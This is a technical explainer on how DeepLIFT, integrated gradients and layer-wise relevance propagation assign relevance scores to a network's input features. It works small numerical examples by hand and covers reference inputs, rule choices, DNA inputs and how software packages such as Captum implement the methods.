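# DeepLIFT and related relevance propagation methods: scores, reference inputs and the selection of input regions

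## What a relevance score says about one prediction

Relevance propagation methods explain a single prediction of a neural network. They start from one number, such as the network's score for the class "dog" in a photograph, and distribute it backward, layer by layer, until every input feature (such as a pixel or a letter of DNA) has a signed share. This share is the feature's relevance score, which many papers call an "attribution". One widely used method is DeepLIFT, short for Deep Learning Important FeaTures. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) presented it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, with tests on handwritten digits and simulated DNA. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is an older, related method. Users often keep the highest-scoring features and report them as the region of the image or stretch of the sequence that mattered.

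### The network and its outputs

In a feed-forward network, numbers enter at the first layer and move toward the output without loops. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Unit $j$ therefore computes

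$$\max(0, z_j), \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j .$$

Training sets the weights and biases. The explanation comes afterwards and leaves them as they are.

The following example uses a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is a 3-by-3 image in which a white pixel has the value 1 and a black pixel the value 0. One ReLU unit detects a vertical bar. It has weights of 2, 3 and 1 on the middle column, from top to bottom, a weight of −1 on each of the six pixels at the sides, and a bias of −1. A second output, for "bar along the top", adds up the top row. The only white pixels in the example image are the middle column and one stray pixel in the top right corner. The vertical-bar unit's weighted sum is 2 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 5. Adding the bias gives 4, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The other output is 2.

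These raw class scores, 4 and 2, are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total,

$$P_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}},$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ on input $x$. Here that gives 0.88 for the vertical bar and 0.12 for the top bar. The class whose score the user wants to explain is the target class, and it is usually the correct class or the one the network ranked first.

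Most work explains a class's logit rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave one reason, which is that a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. Shrikumar and colleagues gave another, which is that an input's score for the probability can shrink even when the input grows. Suppose a logit is the sum of two inputs, and a sigmoid (the two-class version of softmax) turns it into a probability, which is 0.5 when both inputs are zero. With inputs of 50 and 0, the probability is almost 1, and the first input gets the whole rise of about 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each input gets about 0.25, so the first input's score has halved even though the input has doubled. Scores for the logit do not shrink in this way. However, a feature that raises every logit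 equally gets a positive logit score for every class, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. To correct for this, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class.

### One prediction, not the whole model

A local explanation describes why a model gave one output for one input. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, contrast it with a global explanation, which describes general patterns in the model's behaviour across a dataset.

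The 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues contains both a global and a local example. For the global one, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the logit of a chosen class was high. The resulting image shows what the network responds to for that class, independent of any particular photograph. For the local one, they took a real photograph and ranked its pixels by their influence on the class score.

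In a purely linear model the distinction would matter less, because each feature has the same weight everywhere. In a ReLU network, the input determines which units are active, so a feature's influence can vary between inputs. On an all-black image, the toy network's vertical-bar unit receives −1 and outputs zero, and its output stays at zero if any one pixel is brightened slightly. The centre pixel therefore has no influence near that image, even though it has the largest weight in the network.

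### Removing a feature, or nudging it

The most direct way to score a feature is to remove it and measure how the logit changes. The leave-one-out score is the logit on the original input minus the logit after replacing that one feature, typically with zero. Blackening the centre pixel of the toy image lowers the logit from 4 to 1, so the centre pixel scores 3. The other two pixels of the bar score 2 and 1. The stray corner pixel scores −1 because blackening it raises the logit by 1.

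Removing features one at a time takes one forward pass (one run of the network) per feature, plus the original run. A 100-by-100 image, with each pixel as a feature, needs 10,001 passes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that methods of this family can take hours on a single image. They also found that the resulting relevance map depends on how much is removed at a time. When they covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the map highlighted the main subject only with the larger squares.

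A more basic problem is that leave-one-out scores can miss redundant inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. If both inputs equal 1, removing either one does not change the output, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to zero.

The gradient takes much less computation. It is the derivative of the logit with respect to each feature, or the rate at which the logit changes when the feature changes slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass compute it for any number of features. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels at each pixel and called the result a saliency map.

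A gradient measures sensitivity, though, which is not the same as contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the gap with two investments. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so the gradients are 1.05 and 10, and anyone with money to add should put it in the second. But suppose the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. Of the final 115,000 dollars, 105,000 came from the first. To get from sensitivity to contribution one multiplies by the amount actually present, which gives the score known as gradient times input:

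$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

On the toy image this gives scores of 2, 3 and 1 for the bar and −1 for the stray pixel, the same as leave-one-out. The scores add up to 5, while the logit is 4, because the logit also includes a bias of −1 that is not assigned to any pixel.

Gradient times input also fails wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though the output is higher than at $x = 0$.

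Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a chosen starting input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness or, in the DeepLIFT literature, summation-to-delta. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference. DeepLIFT aims to satisfy the same property in a single backward pass by using finite differences instead of gradients.

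### Important compared with what?

The starting input $x'$ is the reference input, or baseline. Every contribution needs something like it. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. A pixel can't be left out of a network's input, because every input slot must hold some number, so somebody has to choose a number to represent its absence. Leave-one-out uses zero. Gradient times input also uses zero, though less visibly. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that multiplying by the input amounts to measuring from an input of all zeros.

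*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much scores can depend on the reference input, using the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first feature gets 0 because its value has not changed, and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, because each divides up the change in output from a different reference.

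Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference input by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-zero image, since zero is the background. For DNA they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence itself. Zero is the usual default elsewhere, and *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small test models for explanation methods, adopts it because people typically consider it neutral. Whether it is neutral depends on the data. Higgs and colleagues worked with a simulated physical system that never visits the all-zero state. If the user first standardises the inputs by subtracting their means, as is common, zero becomes the average state, and the same formula then measures departures from the average.

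### The scores describe the model

These formulas refer only to what is inside the network. A high score on a patch of a medical scan means that the network's output depended on that patch, relative to the reference, but it is not evidence that the patch contains disease.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee physically correct relevance scores. Higgs and colleagues showed this with a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that serves as a standard example of chaos. Because the equations are known, they could apply the scoring formulas directly to the physics and compare the results with the network's scores. The forecasts were nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.9999 on held-out data, yet the network's scores could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best. This is one small system, and most applications have no known equations to compare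 with.

Sarpong and Commey list interpretations from published applied papers that the scores do not support without strong further assumptions. One is that a feature with a high score is important for the underlying phenomenon. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, which is wrong even as a statement about the model. In the toy network, integrated gradients from a black reference gives the centre pixel a score of 2.4, but raising its brightness by one unit would add 3 to the logit.

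### From scores to a region

The 2.4 comes from how the vertical-bar unit responds as the toy image brightens from black to its final state. The sum entering the unit rises steadily from −1 to 4, so the unit is inactive for the first fifth of the way and active for the rest. Each white pixel therefore scores 0.8 times its weight. The third grid below shows these scores, and the fourth shows the scores for the same network and image with an all-white reference.

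```
image       weights        scores from       scores from
                           black reference   white reference

0  1  1     -1   2  -1     0   1.6  -0.8     0.8   0   0
0  1  0     -1   3  -1     0   2.4   0       0.8   0   0.8
0  1  0     -1   1  -1     0   0.8   0       0.8   0   0.8
```

To select a region from a map, the user picks a threshold and keeps the pixels that score above it. With the black reference, a threshold of 0.5 selects the whole bar, a threshold of 1 drops the bottom pixel, and a threshold of 2 leaves only the centre. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues similarly took the pixels above the 95% quantile of their saliency maps as a first estimate of the object's region. They then used colour to extend that region, because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object and no threshold would recover the rest.

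The reference matters at least as much as the threshold here. Both score maps add up to 4, because the logit is zero on both the all-black and all-white images. But a pixel that equals its reference always scores zero, so with the white reference, a threshold of 0.5 selects the five black pixels and none of the bar. This can be read as the network responding to the bar's dark surroundings. That reading is correct for this network, because white pixels at the sides would have lowered the logit.

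The selected region also changes with the target output. For "bar along the top", with the black reference, a threshold of 0.5 selects the top of the bar and the stray corner pixel, which counted against the vertical bar.

Besides the model, the input and the scoring method, a selected region depends on the choice of target output, reference and threshold. A picture of the region alone doesn't show these three choices. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for papers that use such scores therefore includes the exact output explained, the reference, and any thresholding or other processing between the raw scores and the figure.

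## How DeepLIFT computes its scores

DeepLIFT runs the network once on the reference input and once on the actual input, recording the value of every unit both times. It then works backward from the target output, dividing the change in each unit among the units that feed into it. Integrated gradients, by contrast, evaluates the gradient at many points between the two inputs.

### Differences from the reference

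DeepLIFT compares the target output's value on the actual input, $t$, with its value on the reference input, $t^0$. The difference-from-reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. Every unit in the network has such a difference. The user chooses only the reference input, and running the network on it gives the reference value of every unit in the later layers.

Shrikumar and colleagues assign each input difference $\Delta x_i$ a contribution $C_{x_i \to t}$, the part of $\Delta t$ that they attribute to it, and require that

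$$\sum_i C_{x_i \to t} = \Delta t .$$

This property, called summation-to-delta, applies to the units of any layer that together determine $t$, so the method can score hidden units as well as input features. For some vision tasks, the documentation of the original DeepLIFT software suggests scoring a higher convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It also warns that the signs of the scores are often misread. A negative score means that the feature moved the output below its reference value, while an unimportant feature has a score near zero.

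Summation-to-delta fixes only the sum of the scores. If two inputs together raise an output by 3, scores of 0 and 3 satisfy it, and so do scores of 1.5 and 1.5. DeepLIFT's rules for individual layers determine the split, and its two rules for nonlinear units can give different results.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

The method passes multipliers backward, and converts them to contributions only at the end. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it:

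$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}.$$

It resembles a partial derivative, except that it describes a finite step instead of an infinitesimal one. The resemblance extends to the chain rule. If inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then Shrikumar and colleagues define

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}.$$

This definition keeps the total right. Multiplying by $\Delta x_i$ and adding up over the inputs gives

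$$\sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z} = \sum_j m_{y_j \to z} \sum_i C_{x_i \to y_j} = \sum_j m_{y_j \to z}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta z .$$

If the contributions add up correctly across each layer, they also add up correctly across the whole network, so DeepLIFT only needs a rule for each type of layer. This guarantees that the total is correct, but an individual input's share may not match how much the output would change if someone changed that input and ran the network again.

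### The Linear and Rescale rules

A weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ has the same bias in both runs, so the bias drops out of the difference:

$$\Delta y = \sum_i w_i\, \Delta x_i .$$

The Linear rule gives input $i$ the contribution $w_i \Delta x_i$, which makes the multiplier equal to the weight. Biases never receive a score.

A nonlinear function of a single input, $y = f(x)$, leaves nothing to divide, because only $x$ can have caused the change in $y$. The Rescale rule therefore sets

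$$m_{x \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

This is the slope of the straight line joining the points on the curve of $f$ for the reference and the input. When $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the division becomes numerically unstable, so the software uses the ordinary derivative, which is the limit of the ratio.

In the toy network for detecting a vertical bar, the sum entering the ReLU is −1 on the black reference and 4 on the image, a difference of 5. The ReLU's output rises from 0 to 4, so the multiplier is 4/5, or 0.8, and the pixel scores are 0.8 times the weights. Integrated gradients gave the same scores after averaging the gradient along the whole line. The two methods agree here because the network has a single nonlinear unit, but they can differ in deeper networks.

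The Rescale rule also handles the saturated network on which leave-one-out scores fail. That network computes

$$h = \max(0,\ 1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h .$$

With both inputs at 1 and a reference of zero for each, the two forward passes give these values:

| | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum entering the ReLU, $1 - i_1 - i_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
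| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Going backward, the multiplier from $h$ to $y$ is −1 by the Linear rule. The ReLU's multiplier is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5, by the Rescale rule. Each input enters the sum with a weight of −1. The product of the three is 0.5, and since each input changed by 1, each scores 0.5. The gradient is zero for both inputs, because the ReLU is inactive at (1, 1) and a small change in either input leaves it inactive. (The paper places the zero in the derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$. That derivative is −1, and the zero is in the derivative of $h$ with respect to the inputs.)

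Gradients cause a different problem at the point where a ReLU switches on. Take a single unit with a bias of −10, so that $y = \max(0, x - 10)$, and a reference of $x = 0$:

| $x$ | Output | Gradient times input | DeepLIFT, Rescale rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

Between the first two rows, the output rises by only 0.1, while gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.1. The balancing −10 is assigned to the bias, which a relevance map does not show. The Rescale score rises continuously with the output. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the unduly high scores that gradient times input could give to weak pattern matches in simulated DNA to its jump.

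### Inputs that cancel each other

The Rescale rule can still give a misleading split when one input offsets another inside a nonlinear unit. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \max(0,\ i_1 - i_2).$$

For the input (5, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the sum entering the ReLU is 2. The Linear rule attributes 5 of this sum to the first input and −3 to the second. The ReLU also outputs 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1 and the contributions remain 5 and −3. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from $i_1$, so the first input's score is 5 − 5 = 0 and the second's is 0 − (−3) = 3.

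These scores add up to the output of 3, but the first input gets a score of 0, as if it were irrelevant, even though setting either input to zero would have reduced the output to zero. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also give 0 and 3, because the gradient with respect to the first input, which is the larger one, is zero all along the line from the reference.

The remedy is to track upward and downward pushes separately. Shrikumar and colleagues split each unit's difference into a positive and a negative component, $\Delta x = \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-$. At a weighted sum, the Linear rule sorts the terms by sign:

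$$\Delta y^+ = \sum_i \max(0,\ w_i \Delta x_i), \qquad \Delta y^- = \sum_i \min(0,\ w_i \Delta x_i) .$$

A hidden unit can have a difference of exactly zero because large positive and negative components cancel. It would then add nothing to either sum, and the inputs behind it would receive no score through it. To prevent this, the rule assigns the unit a multiplier of $0.5\,w_i$ toward each sum.

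Under the Rescale rule, both components of a nonlinear unit's input receive the same multiplier, $\Delta y / \Delta x$. A second rule, RevealCancel, computes one for each:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big],$$

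$$m_{x^+ \to y^+} = \frac{\Delta y^+}{\Delta x^+}, \qquad m_{x^- \to y^-} = \frac{\Delta y^-}{\Delta x^-}.$$

Each component's effect is an average of two measurements, one with the component added first and one with it added after the other component. Shapley values, a concept from game theory, similarly divide a joint result among players by averaging over the orders in which the players join.

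For the minimum at (5, 3), the positive component entering the ReLU is 5 and the negative one is −3. The positive component raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5 when added first, but only from 0 to 2 when added second, because the sum then starts at −3. Its average effect is 3.5. The negative component has no effect when added first, since the output is already 0, and lowers the output from 5 to 2 when added second, so its average effect is −1.5. The two averages add up to 2, the ReLU's actual output. The minimum is $i_1$ minus this output, so the first input gets a score of 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and the second gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. In general, this rule gives each input half of the minimum.

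However, RevealCancel only separates the inputs that push a unit upward from those that push it downward. Each group has its own multiplier, so an input's share within its group is still proportional to its weighted difference.

### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel accounts for the effect that the positive and negative changes in a unit's input would each have without the other, so it can assign nonzero scores even when the unit's output does not change. Suppose a ReLU receives a sum of −10 on the reference. On the actual input, the positive changes total 12 and the negative changes total −6, so the sum is −4. The ReLU outputs zero both times, and the Rescale rule gives every input a contribution of zero through it. The positive changes alone, however, would have raised the sum to 2, and the ReLU would have output 2. RevealCancel averages the effects over the two orders in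 which the changes can be added, and assigns +1 to the positive changes and −1 to the negative ones. These contributions cancel in the total but appear as separate scores on the input.

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale when sums below the firing point are just noise, because the scores RevealCancel derives from them are noise too. They applied this to their DNA models, whose convolutional layers slide small pattern detectors along the sequence. Using Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the later, fully connected layer gave less noisy scores than using RevealCancel throughout. They suggest that when a detector does not fire at a position, the sequence there probably resembles its pattern only by chance, but they did not test this separately. The combination became the default for genomics in their software. On handwritten digits, where they erased high-scoring pixels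 to turn one digit into another, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse. The better rule therefore depends on the data and the layer, and there is little theory to guide the choice for a new kind of data.

### One backward pass

Multipliers obey a chain rule, so software can compute them with the same code that computes gradients. Captum, an explanation library from Meta for the PyTorch framework, stacks the actual input and the reference into one batch and runs the network forward. During the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of each nonlinear unit with the ratio of the unit's output difference to its input difference. It keeps the ordinary derivative if the input difference is smaller than $10^{-10}$. Finally, it multiplies each input feature's multiplier by that feature's difference from the reference.

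One backward pass computes the scores of all features for one target output and one reference. Users who average over several references repeat the computation for each one. The averaged scores then add up to the output minus the mean output over the references.

RevealCancel is hard to fit into this scheme because it needs two multipliers, while a gradient has one value. Captum implements only Rescale, and according to the DeepLIFT documentation, so do DeepExplain and DeepSHAP. The R package innsight offers both rules, according to its source documentation, *Deep learning important features (DeepLift)*, but uses Rescale by default. If a paper reports "DeepLIFT scores" without naming the rule, they therefore most likely come from Rescale, even though the 2017 paper recommends RevealCancel for the minimum and similar cases. Captum and innsight both use an all-zero reference if the user does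 not supply one.

### Choosing the output to explain

Summation-to-delta is the reason for preferring logits to probabilities. In the two-input sigmoid example, the contributions can total at most 0.5, however strong the inputs, because the probability can rise only from 0.5 to 1. For inputs of 100 and 100, the contributions to the logit are 100 and 100. (The printed paper mistakenly gives the sigmoid output for these inputs as very close to 0 instead of 1.)

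As a formula, the correction that Shrikumar and colleagues suggest for features that raise every logit is

$$C'_c = C_c - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} C_k ,$$

where $C_k$ is the feature's contribution to the logit of class $k$ and $n$ is the number of classes. In the toy network, with the black reference, the four white pixels have these scores:

| Pixel | Vertical bar | Top bar | Vertical bar, corrected |
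|---|---|---|---|
| Top centre | 1.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Top right (stray) | −0.8 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Bottom centre | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The top of the bar drops from second place to third because it supports both classes. The corrected scores add up to 1, which is the vertical bar's logit of 4 minus the mean logit of 3. A threshold of 0.5 selects the whole bar with the raw scores, but only its centre with the corrected ones. Both selections are faithful to the network, but the second applies to the vertical bar's lead over the average class rather than to its logit.

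Software packages differ in which output they explain by default. The original DeepLIFT package explains the layer before the final sigmoid or softmax, and innsight ignores the last activation function unless the user asks for it. Captum explains whatever the model returns. Its documentation illustrates the method with a classifier that returns probabilities, so a user who copies that example gets the compressed scores.

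### DNA and other one-hot inputs

Networks that take DNA sequences as input usually use one-hot encoding, which represents each position by four numbers, one for each letter in the order A, C, G, T. The letter present has the value 1 and the others 0, so A is [1, 0, 0, 0]. With an all-zero reference, only the value for the letter present differs from the reference, so only that letter receives a score. Absent letters can also receive scores if the reference is not all zeros.

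The GitHub discussion *Mean-normalize hypothetical contributions* works through a position where the sequence has an A and the reference has a C. The table below follows its steps with illustrative multipliers.

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Raw contribution | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
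| Score placed on the letter present | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothetical score | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 |

The raw contributions divide the effect into 2 for the presence of A and −0.5 for the absence of C. Since the presence of A entails the absence of C, reporting them separately makes little sense. Users usually add up the contributions of all four letters and assign the sum to the letter that is present. If they discarded the scores of absent letters instead, they would report 2 rather than 1.5, and the scores would no longer add up to the change in the output.

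The last row asks what each letter would have scored at this position. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, introduced such hypothetical scores for a program that groups high-scoring stretches of DNA into recurring patterns, called motifs. The calculation keeps the multipliers from the actual sequence and changes only the difference-from-reference. If $m_k$ is the multiplier of letter $k$ and $r_k$ its value in the reference, the hypothetical score of letter $\ell$ is

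$$H_\ell = m_\ell - \sum_k r_k m_k .$$

C scores zero in the table because the reference is also C. Averaging over many shuffled references removes most such zeros. If the reference is instead the letters' background frequencies, for example 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the same multipliers give scores of 1.05, −0.45, −1.95 and 0.55.

Hypothetical scores help when a protein tolerates more than one letter at some position. Suppose a model has learned to respond to both GATAA and GATTA. On a sequence with GATAA, the ordinary scores at the fourth position show only the A, while the hypothetical scores are high for T as well. The clustering program can then recognise the two versions as one motif. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues found that this information improved their results and compare it to an autocomplete of the sequence.

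A hypothetical score does not predict the effect of a mutation, because changing a letter can switch hidden units on or off, which would also change the multipliers. The reasons given in the GitHub discussion for keeping the multipliers fixed are that the aim is to learn which patterns the model detects in the original sequence, and that even one substitution can alter which motifs seem to be present. Measuring the effect of a mutation requires making the change and running the model again.

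DeepLIFT's scores must add up to the change in the output, so a large discrepancy usually points to an error in the software. This check doesn't work on hypothetical scores, because they include letters that are not in the sequence and do not belong in the sum. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for tangermeme, a Python toolkit for sequence models, shows this with a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. The computation was correct, but Captum's built-in check reported discrepancies of 2.3 to 3.8 for 20 shuffled references when it was run after the conversion to hypothetical scores. When it was run on the raw contributions, it reported discrepancies of around one ten-millionth, no more than rounding error.

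### From the 2016 preprint to the 2017 paper

Many papers cite DeepLIFT by an earlier preprint, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which describes a different version. The preprint already includes differences-from-reference, summation-to-delta, multipliers and the chain rule. Its rule for ReLUs and other functions of one input is the one the 2017 paper named Rescale. It does not separate positive from negative contributions, so it has no RevealCancel rule, and its method gives the two inputs scores of 0 and 3 for the minimum at (5, 3).

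The handling of DNA and softmax also changed between the 2016 and 2017 papers. The 2016 paper adjusted the network's weights before computing scores. For softmax, it subtracted from each weight in the last layer the mean of that weight over the classes, which has the same effect as correcting the contributions afterwards. For DNA, it subtracted the mean of the four letters' weights at each position of a first-layer detector, added the subtracted amount to the bias, and used an all-zero reference. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged, because exactly one letter is present at every position. It also makes the all-zero reference equivalent to one in which each letter has the value 0.25. The 2017 paper dropped the adjustment and used background frequencies or shuffled sequences as the reference instead.

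The preprint includes some rules that the 2017 paper omits. For a product of two units, each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's actual and reference values. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero reference, this gives each factor 0.5, as integrated gradients does. For a unit that outputs the largest of its inputs, as in the max-pooling layers of image networks, the preprint assigns the whole change to the input with the largest actual value. This fails if that input has not changed from its reference value. With actual values of 2 and 1 and reference values of 2 and 4, the maximum falls from 4 to 2, but the first input, now the largest, has a difference of zero. The 2017 paper lists max operations and recurrent networks, which rely on products, among its open questions.

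Software packages have since filled these gaps in different ways. For max-pooling, Captum assigns a rise in the maximum to the input that is largest on the actual data and a fall to the one that was largest on the reference, so in this example the second unit gets −2. By default, innsight follows the largest input, which can break summation-to-delta, but it can also spread the change evenly over the pooled units. Captum's current code also has rules for products, matrix multiplication and the minimum of two values. At (5, 3), Captum assigns 1.5 to each input if the network calls the minimum as a single operation, but 0 and 3 if the network builds it from a subtraction and a ReLU.

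## How layer-wise relevance propagation computes its scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the network's output from a single run on the actual input, whereas DeepLIFT divides up the difference in output between two runs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and noted that it requires no second point besides the input image. Later work showed that its rules do compare the input with a reference point, but one that the user does not choose.

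### Conservation

LRP sets the relevance of the target output to its value, $f_c(x)$. Each unit then splits its relevance among the units that feed into it, and a unit's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. If nothing is lost or added along the way, the total is the same in every layer:

$$f_c(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(0)} .$$

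Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 0 is the input. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation constraint rather than by one particular formula, and many rules satisfy it.

The constraint alone does not determine the scores. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a map giving every pixel an equal share of the output satisfies it, and so does a map giving the whole output to the first pixel. As with DeepLIFT, the scores depend mostly on the rules for splitting relevance.

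### The rules

The basic rule splits a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its weighted sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j .$$

A nonlinear function has only one input, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

In the toy network, the vertical-bar unit's relevance and weighted sum are both 4, so the scores match those from gradient times input: 2, 3 and 1 for the bar and −1 for the stray pixel. The remaining −1 goes to the bias, which the rule treats as one more input with a constant value of 1. In general, the inputs of unit $j$ together receive $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, and the bias receives the rest.

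If $z_j$ is close to zero while the individual contributions are large, the shares can grow without limit. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ also absorbs relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and no bias, a unit whose sum is 10 passes on ten elevenths of its relevance, while a unit whose sum is 0.1 passes on only one eleventh. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore suppresses relevance passing through weakly active units.

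The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$ and the bias left out, it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ji} + \gamma w_{ji}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}\,R_j .$$

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(w_{ji}x_i)^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{(w_{ji}x_i)^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

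The superscripts denote the sizes of the positive and negative parts, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their totals, including the bias. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and the condition $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Setting both parameters to one half, as in their example, would give the stray pixel in the toy image a score of +1, even though that pixel lowered the output. Later papers use a minus sign and a non-negative $\beta$, so an input that contributes negatively to a unit with positive relevance can't receive a positive share of that relevance.

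The rules give these scores on the toy image:

| Rule | Top | Centre | Bottom | Stray pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.45 | 2.18 | 0.73 | −0.36 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2.67 | 4 | 1.33 | −2 | 6 |

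Changing $\alpha$ doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels in a network with a single unit, but it can reverse the ranking when there are more units. For the minimum of 5 and 3, built from a subtraction and a ReLU, the alpha-beta rule gives the inputs scores of 3 and 0 with $\alpha = 1$, and 0 and 3 with $\alpha = 2$. Both pairs add up to the output, but neither matches the even split that DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule produces.

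### Why practitioners mix rules

Most users apply different rules in different layers. In deep networks, gradients can be noisy, and the epsilon rule passes that noise on to the relevance map. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, found the noise pronounced in vision transformers but not visible in large language models. They therefore use the gamma rule for the linear layers of vision transformers and the epsilon rule elsewhere. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, report that the epsilon rule works well for language, while other rules suit convolutional layers better.

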